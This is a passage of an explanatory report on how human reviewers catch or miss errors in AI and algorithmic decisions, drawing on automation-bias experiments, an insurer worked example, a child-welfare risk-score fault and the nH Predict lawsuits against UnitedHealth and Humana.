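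Overall, then, these clinicians gave up a right answer about one time in six, but they accepted a much larger share of the AI's errors. In the endoscopy study, final decisions matched the AI output 81% of the time, and 11% of those matches were wrong. Doctor and AI thus shared a mistake in about 9% of all decisions. The AI was wrong in 20% of them, so the doctors accepted roughly 45% of its errors. In most of these cases, they had apparently made the same mistake before they saw the output.

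The same arithmetic gives about 70% for the heart traces. Those clinicians were right only 56% of the time on their own, so they were often unable to correct a wrong diagnosis. An underwriter judging an unfamiliar kind of building may have a similar problem.

### Is AI advice special?

People also follow bad advice from colleagues. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. But they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the well-tested and less-tested advisers.

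A larger experiment did find an effect of the AI label, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the rest saw work with only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI.

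A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either case. The table shows how far off teachers were on average after making their changes.

| Error in the original mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label made the remaining error for harsh marks 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, and about 14% larger in the raw averages. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks.

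The label's effect was smaller than the error that teachers left in place under either label. They had a list showing whether each answer was correct, but their marks were still off by about half of the original three points or more. Goulas and colleagues did not ask for the teachers' own marks first, so it is unclear how many would have marked the work wrongly without seeing the mark of 5. But because the labels were assigned at random, it is fairly safe to attribute the extra error to the belief that an AI had given the mark.

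If underwriters respond like these teachers, they would be less likely to overturn a wrongful refusal from a model than one from a colleague, but about equally likely to overturn an overgenerous acceptance from either. Nobody has tested this, and a mark in a survey is very different from a refused insurance policy. The pattern would be bad for customers, because harsh errors are the ones that hurt them.

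### Accepting advice that fits

Some researchers doubt that people generally defer to AI. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

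The finding is less solid than its name suggests, because it did not recur in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

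Because of selective adherence, a reviewer who overrides many outputs may look independent but still accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. For example, a claims adjuster who expects fraud in a certain neighbourhood might question a weak fraud flag on a claim from elsewhere but accept an equally weak one on a claim from that neighbourhood. The average catch rate would not show this difference, so an insurer would have to calculate the rate separately for different groups of customers.

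The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for this problem among people whose work is closer to underwriting. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

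About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their review did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Before choosing, both Germans and Italians had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences.

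EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in a Commission summary of the result that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), another Commission summary, stressed that they were just as likely to follow a system built for fairness as one that was not. Both can be true, because people can reject a lot of advice without rejecting bad advice more often than good. If reviewers at the invented insurer overrode 30% of outputs regardless of quality, they would correct 120 wrong outputs and spoil 2,880 right ones.

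The experiment doesn't measure how often people switched to wrong advice, because participants with an AI always saw its recommendation before choosing between two applicants. Other work suggests that people defer more to AI in hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory study in which people's choices followed the bias in the AI's recommendations. How far people follow a biased system probably depends on the task and on how obvious the bias is, so neither result gives a general rate for recruiters or lenders.

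### Rejecting advice that is right

Across the four medical studies, underreliance was more common than overreliance. Clinicians kept a wrong answer about two times in three when the AI output was right, and gave up a right answer about one time in six when the output was wrong. The AI still helped overall. Campagner and colleagues estimate that it prevented one mistake for about every 11 decisions, but it would have prevented more if clinicians had accepted more of its corrections.

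Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected right advice in about 45% of trials and accepted wrong advice in 9% or less. This comparison is probably misleading, because the researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice, including people who were already right. Only about half of the trials had right advice, so the 45% means that participants were counted as rejecting it in about nine in ten of those trials.

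*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with professional radiologists, provides better evidence of underreliance. Showing the radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although a blurred image, like a supplier's faulty record, can cause both the person and the model to make errors.

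The radiologists did benefit from contextual information that the AI did not have. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

Research on other tasks supports part of that conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. The combination tended to do better when people used AI to create something, such as a text.

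The invented insurer illustrates how a person working with an AI can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an underwriter working alone would decide 10% of the 10,000 applications wrongly, and the AI decides 4% wrongly. Suppose also that the underwriter's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and that the underwriter responds to AI outputs as the clinicians did.

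The AI is right about 9,600 applications. The underwriter at first gets 960 of these wrong, then switches to the AI's correct answer on 320 and keeps the wrong answer on the other 640. The AI is wrong about 400 applications. The underwriter at first makes the same mistake as the AI on 40 of these and gets 360 right, but then switches to the AI's wrong answer on 60 of the 360.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions a month |
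|---|---|
| Underwriter alone | 1,000 |
| Underwriter with AI | 740 |
| AI alone | 400 |

The underwriter corrects 300 of the AI's 400 errors, a catch rate of 75%, but also overrides 640 correct outputs. The insurer would therefore make fewer mistakes if it left the decisions to the model. A manager who saw only the catch rate would wrongly think the review was excellent.

The example leaves out two things that could change the result. Some errors do much more harm than others, so 300 corrected refusals might be worth 640 slightly wrong prices. The underwriter in the example also has no information that the AI lacks. A reviewer who has a letter from the customer, or the building permit for a new roof, can correct errors that reading the same file more carefully would not reveal.

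The 75% catch rate also assumes that the underwriter's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, which is optimistic. If both work from the same faulty records, the underwriter's first answer might also be wrong in 300 of the 400 cases the AI gets wrong. The underwriter would then start with 100 right answers and keep about 83 of them. The catch rate would fall to about 21%, even though the underwriter was no more inclined to defer to the AI.

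### Underwriters, adjusters and loan officers

No published study appears to have measured how often underwriters or claims adjusters accept wrong AI outputs in their daily work. Insurers may know more than they publish, as with data errors, though AM Best's Imsirovic had seen little documentation of their human review.

Evidence from lending is also thin. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, chose credit decisions as the first case study in its project on human review of automated decisions. It concluded that human judgement is indispensable there, particularly in ambiguous cases. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how many errors human reviewers catch. Hiring is similarly hard to study. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the University of Washington study, told HCAMag that real hiring data is almost impossible to get because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns.

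The closest thing to a field result comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its computer had referred to an investigator. The review covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out any wrong accusations that investigators had stopped earlier, and there may have been many. The 44% is therefore not the share of errors that investigators missed.

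People could accept wrong AI outputs more often in insurance than in laboratory experiments. In the medical and aircraft experiments, the AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, so participants had many chances to notice that it made mistakes. An underwriter whose system is right 96% of the time has fewer such chances, and people tend to check a highly accurate system less. In most of the experiments, participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the AI output, whereas an underwriter may see the score as soon as the file opens.

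People in the experiments also had plenty of evidence to check the AI's output against. The teachers had a list of correct answers, and Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds in which an important part of the aircraft was hidden. Anna's underwriter may have only a score. The input checks also come first and remove many of the files with a visible contradiction, so the 100 bad files that remain are likely to be harder for a person to catch than the original 400 were.

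Other differences between the experiments and underwriting could make the laboratory rates too high. An underwriter can take more than ten seconds, phone the customer and ask a colleague. A wrong decision can cost the employer money and damage the underwriter's reputation, whereas the Greek teachers lost nothing by marking carelessly. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, the participants were laypeople, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. Professional knowledge should help people catch wrong outputs, but the results for teachers, bankers and doctors show that it doesn't always do so.

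Some of these differences would raise the acceptance rate in insurance and others would lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. Even within medicine, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted ranged from about 13% for the spine X-rays to about 70% for the heart traces. For the invented insurer's 400 wrong outputs, that would mean between about 50 and 280 uncorrected errors a month, a range too wide to plan with.

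Competent people accept a substantial share of wrong AI outputs, including some they could have corrected from the evidence in front of them. This general finding applies to insurance better than any of the specific rates do. Until an insurer has tested its own reviewers, it would be prudent to assume that they miss about half of the errors they could detect from the file and nearly all other errors.

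## Why do reviewers miss errors, and when do they catch bad data?

An underwriter may miss an error because they didn't look, checking would have taken too long, overriding the system would have got them into trouble, or nothing in the file contradicted the output. An insurer has to find out which of these happened, since a training course won't help an underwriter who has three minutes per file.

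### Attention and effort

People use automated advice as a shortcut partly because concentrating is tiring. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Distraction can contribute to such errors, but researchers have also found them among medical staff who had only one task.

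Disagreeing with an AI output usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures but presented them as extracted by an AI. Some participants, chosen at random, only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to find and type in the right ones.

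Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

An insurer that requires a written reason for every override might see a similar effect. In the first example of the invented insurer, reviewers corrected 100 wrong outputs a month and made 300 right ones wrong. If the requirement reduced both kinds of override by a tenth, the insurer would make 20 fewer wrong decisions a month, but ten more of the model's errors would reach customers.

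Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong. Participants who began with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards than those who began with three right ones. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a questionnaire a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. It was only 75 pence, and a bonus can't help someone who doesn't understand the rules of the task. Other research suggests that people check more when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, five of which used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four studies that found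 no automation bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs.

### When it is reasonable not to check

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programmer who skims AI-written code as making a cost-benefit decision. If the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming is rational even for someone who intends to be careful. The same reasoning applies to an underwriter. If a share *e* of outputs are wrong, a check catches a share *k* of those, and each uncaught error costs *L*, then a check that costs *c* is worthwhile only if

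*e* × *k* × *L* > *c*

Suppose reviewing an output takes 15 minutes, costs $15 and catches half of the errors. If 4% of outputs are wrong, the review pays for itself when the average error costs more than $750. Once input checks have cut the share of wrong outputs to 1%, the average error has to cost more than $3,000. Reviewing all 10,000 files would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 17 full-time jobs. If a typical error costs $200, it makes more sense to accept the outputs unchecked and spend the underwriters' time on other work.

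But 100 wrong outputs a month then reach customers, and a few of them may do far more than $200 of harm. The underwriter may also value the check less than the customer does, because it takes the underwriter's time and the customer bears much of the loss from an error.

Reviewers also have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an underwriter who handles 20 files a day will see a wrong one about once a week, and has a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 files (0.99⁵⁰). Each file without an error makes checking the next one feel less worthwhile.

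Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this reasoning into a model of a recruiter. An AI's signal tells the recruiter the probability *P* that a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the signal or pay a cost *C* to examine the candidate and learn the truth. If a right decision is worth 1, an examination is worthwhile only when

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

With *C* at 0.1, the recruiter examines candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and follows the AI on the rest. A more accurate AI gives more probabilities near 0% or 100%, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. The table applies the model's formulas to a pool in which half the candidates are good.

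| AI alone is right | Candidates accepted or rejected unexamined | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

When the AI improves from 75% to 85%, the recruiter is right to examine fewer candidates, even though this leads to more mistakes. With the weaker AI, the recruiter examines 80 of every 100 candidates and makes one mistake, for a combined loss of 9 from examinations and mistakes. With the better AI, the recruiter examines 49 and makes 1.6 mistakes, for a combined loss of 6.5. The additional candidates who are misjudged do not benefit from this reduction.

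In the model, an examination always reveals the truth. But real recruiters and underwriters make mistakes even when they try hard, so following a good AI may reduce accuracy less than the table suggests, or even improve it.

### Recruiters who had better AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good at mathematics each applicant was. He randomly gave each recruiter either no advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

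Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent longer on each application and followed the AI's advice less often than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They also judged applicants more accurately, mainly because of the experienced recruiters among them, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the simple percentage of correct decisions from the paper's results. It was 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI, so even less effort would have improved their accuracy.

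Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They said the company was "very pleased" with the better AI's candidates but only "pleased" with the weaker one's, and either the wording or the percentages could have affected how hard recruiters tried. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people try less hard when they believe an AI is good, but it is not a good reason to buy a worse model.

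### Time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test.

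In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 cases each). But with the countdown, these wrong answers missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 points without it. Across all the images, experts also moved their answers further towards the AI's under the countdown.

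With only 19 cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in the rate. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI. The AI still reduced the average error with and without the countdown, so taking it away from busy experts would not have helped them.

A heavy caseload may affect people differently from a countdown. The pathologists had to look at each image even when they had little time, but an underwriter with 60 files to clear can skip the supporting documents.

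### Targets and penalties

Some reviewers follow an output they doubt because it is safer for them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought tools for predicting criminal behaviour were not particularly reliable. They still preferred to use the tools because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The paper also describes doctors who want to prescribe drugs against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. These doctors can be flagged as overprescribers and may even lose their licences.

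An underwriter can face similar pressure without any formal rule. An underwriter who overrides a refusal is on record as having approved the policy if the house burns down, but when they accept a wrong refusal, the customer goes to another insurer and the mistake may never be discovered. A target for agreeing with the system would add to this pressure, and patients suing US health insurers allege that some staff had such targets.

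Accepting a wrong output can also cause problems for the reviewer later. For *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, Taylor (2026) interviewed Ahmad Jackson, a claims adjuster who unknowingly passed on errors from AI summaries to claimants and their lawyers, who were furious with him. A former adjuster told Taylor that customers often don't realise an AI made the mistake and assume the adjuster did.

### Loss of skill

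An underwriter can recognise that a score is wrong only if they can judge the house without it. People who rely on AI can lose that ability through lack of practice, and new staff may never acquire it.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Years of working with an automated system may not protect people as well as years of working without one.

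Insurers are also hiring fewer beginners. Claims Journal reported that advertisements for entry-level claims adjusters had fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for the labour market as a whole, while demand for senior adjusters had risen. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warned that the decline in entry-level hiring could eventually leave too few experienced people to handle complex losses. This is a forecast, since job advertisements don't measure skill, but it is plausible if today's senior adjusters learned their work on the simple claims that AI now handles.

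### When call workers noticed that a score was wrong

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which outputs would be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) instead uses a fault in a real system to study whether experienced staff notice outputs built on bad data.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score at its child welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

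The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real values, the same kind of fault as a failed join that makes an old roof look new. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

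Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly labelled cases must have been wider than nine points. Investigating a wrongly labelled case was not necessarily a mistake, because a family with a lower score may still need an investigation, and workers investigated about 45% of all reports in the study.

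Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

The workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

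Workers corrected scores that were too high much less consistently than scores that were too low, and mainly in the highest band. This is less encouraging for someone like Anna, whose score overstates her house's risk. Child protection workers may also be especially reluctant to miss a child in danger, while underwriters have different worries.

#### What the workers knew

The workers had information the model lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records for themselves. It is unclear whether staff hired later would do as well.

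The screen showed the score but not the data behind it. If it had shown the data, workers might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault. They might instead have trusted the displayed data, stopped opening the original records and missed more errors.

The study can't separate these influences because neither the faulty scores nor access to records was randomly assigned. Some corrected scores also differ from the originals because officials later learned more about who was involved in a case, so the differences don't come only from the errors. The researchers think these changes had less effect than the false zeros.

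### A reviewer who sees only the faulty record

If the hotline workers had seen only the data the model used, a family with several earlier reports would have appeared to have none, and its low score would have looked right. Anna's underwriter is in the same position if the file contains only the supplier's roof age.

For the invented insurer, the evidence in the file can matter more than how carefully underwriters read it. Suppose only 30 of the 100 bad files that get past the input checks contain evidence of the error, and underwriters notice it 60% of the time. They catch 18 errors. If training raised that rate to 90%, they would catch 27. If the insurer instead put evidence of the error in all 100 files and underwriters still noticed it 60% of the time, they would catch 60.

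Reviewers also have to understand the evidence. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules about which emissions counted. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but the participants were not specialists.

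Missing facts may be no harder for people to notice than wrong ones if the text is short. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether a fact was missing or wrong.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can follow a wrong output despite evidence against it. In weak automation bias, the person doesn't consult readily accessible contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the output anyway. "Weak" refers to how little thought the person gives the matter, so the weak form can do just as much harm.

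Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise can find it and recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. A mistake isn't automation bias if the workload or the design of the system makes this unreasonably difficult, or if the person follows the output only to avoid a penalty. The table applies these distinctions to Anna's file.

| Why the underwriter declined Anna | Type of bias | Main responsibility |
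|---|---|---|
| Her answer was one click away, but they didn't open it | Weak | The underwriter, for negligence |
| They read her answer and saw the photograph's date, but trusted the score more | Strong | The underwriter, for giving up their own judgement |
| They had three minutes, and the evidence was in another department's system | Neither | The insurer |
| They thought the score was wrong but feared a penalty for overriding it | Neither | Largely the insurer |

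The last column extends the paper's argument to insurance and is not a statement of the law. An insurer might also share the blame in the first two rows, for example if it told staff that the model was almost never wrong.

One objection to the idea of strong bias is that it may be sensible for people who doubt their own judgement to defer to an AI. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational when a system is much more accurate than people and there is no practical way to check it. But they describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a business with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The AI rates the business as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with such incomes, but follows it because it has usually been right. They argue that this is bias because the officer had a specific reason to trust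 the AI less in this case.

The paper cites the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates as evidence that strong bias exists. That example is doubtful, because the pathologists had made those estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. The paper also describes a better example, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants played a game in which they had to predict whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

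An insurer can't tell from the final decision alone which of these cases occurred, because Anna is refused in all four. A record of which documents the underwriter opened would help identify the first case, although the underwriter could open a document without reading it. To identify the others, the insurer would also have to know how much time the underwriter had, what they thought of the score and what would have happened if they had overridden it.

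## What do the disputes over health insurance denials show?

A doctor's signature on a refusal to pay does not show whether the doctor judged the case or followed the software. Patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana, two of the largest US health insurers, say an algorithm determined when the insurers stopped paying for their nursing care. The insurers say doctors made all of these decisions.

Both companies sell Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities.

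### A forecast of recovery

The algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how a patient will recover after leaving hospital. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million to estimate how long the patient will need care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that it estimates the support a patient will need afterwards, so that staff can arrange home care in time. Its maker, naviHealth, began reviewing nursing care for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of the group in 2020. naviHealth also worked for Humana.

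A forecast like this can be right on average but badly wrong for one person. Suppose four out of five patients with a broken hip can go home after 15 days, but the fifth gets an infection and needs 40. The average is 20 days, half what that patient needs. An insurer that treated the forecast as the fifth patient's actual need would repeat the mistake of Robodebt, which treated people's average income as their actual income.

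### What the patients allege and the insurers answer

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care and therapy from 1 to 20 July, then stopped because it considered more days medically unnecessary. The complaint says his physical therapist had recorded weakness and limited movement, and alleges that UnitedHealth did not review those notes. His family appealed and lost. *Class Action Complaint* (Barrows and Hagood, 2023) makes similar allegations against Humana. JoAnne Barrows, aged 86, was under orders to put no weight on her broken leg for six weeks, but Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks.

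Both complaints allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who departed from the forecast faced discipline or dismissal. Their source for the target is reporting by the medical news site STAT. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says the target appeared in naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

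One per cent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours, so the target probably applied to an average across many patients. In that case, staff could have extended one patient's stay if they shortened another's, but they could not have corrected forecasts that were generally too short. Staff who followed the forecast only because they feared punishment were not showing automation bias.

UnitedHealth replies that its care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's rules to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) likewise denies that the company used the tool to refuse coverage and says that doctors decided each case individually. When the suit began, a Humana spokesman told Axios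 (*Class-action suit accuses another Medicare insurer of using AI to deny care*, 2023) that the company used "augmented" intelligence, which kept people involved in decisions.

### What the courts have decided

The courts have so far ruled on which claims can proceed and which documents UnitedHealth must disclose, but not on whether either insurer used nH Predict to refuse care.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients continue with claims that the company broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The remaining dispute is about whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents had said they would.

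In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky reached a similar result for Humana in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) reports that claims of breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, unjust enrichment and fraud can proceed. The judge reasoned that the patients were mainly challenging the review process they had paid for, not the refusal of benefits itself. She wrote that Humana uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but she was repeating the patients' allegation, which she had to accept as true at that stage.

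Under these rulings, a verdict for either side would not necessarily show whether the software's forecasts were accurate. The patients could win by showing that the software replaced the promised doctors, and the insurers could win by showing that doctors made the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, settled what UnitedHealth has to give the patients' lawyers.

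| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where it does not use the tool |
| Performance, pay and discipline records of staff who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
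| Expected savings on this type of care from buying naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
| Government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Internal investigations into its other algorithms |
| Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | |

The staff records may show whether the 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. But without the data and rules, the patients' experts will find it hard to test whether the forecasts were based on wrong facts. The case may therefore reveal a lot about overreliance but little about input errors.

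The order also cites a 2024 US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A new company took over the reviews when the tool arrived, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures, though the timing is suspicious.

Neither case is close to a verdict. In Kentucky, the patients had until 15 October 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected customers, and Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026). In the UnitedHealth case, Elkins set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the same kind of request and told both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

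Those dates may be pushed back, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines. The patients say they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. UnitedHealth now wants to argue that the patients cannot sue over prices it had filed with the government, as the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains.

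### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure often repeated in news reports and social media posts. It refers to the share of denials reversed on appeal, which the patients' lawyers put at more than 90%. They state this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved.

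The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans.

Even if both numbers are right, they say almost nothing about how many denials are wrong. Of every 1,000 denials, patients would appeal 2 and win 1.8 on average, while nobody would re-examine the other 998. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the unknown share of wrong denials among the rest, then

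Share of denials that are wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

This assumes that every appeal reaches the right result. Since *u* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the true share could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

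| Figures used | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The range is still wide, but its lower limit now shows that insurers reversed at least 300,000 denials from a single year.

According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that about 95% of denied nursing care stays were eventually approved when patients appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for requests naviHealth had processed. The complaint's 90% is therefore plausible as a reversal rate, but a gap of two percentage points is little reason to think that naviHealth's denials were worse than other companies'.

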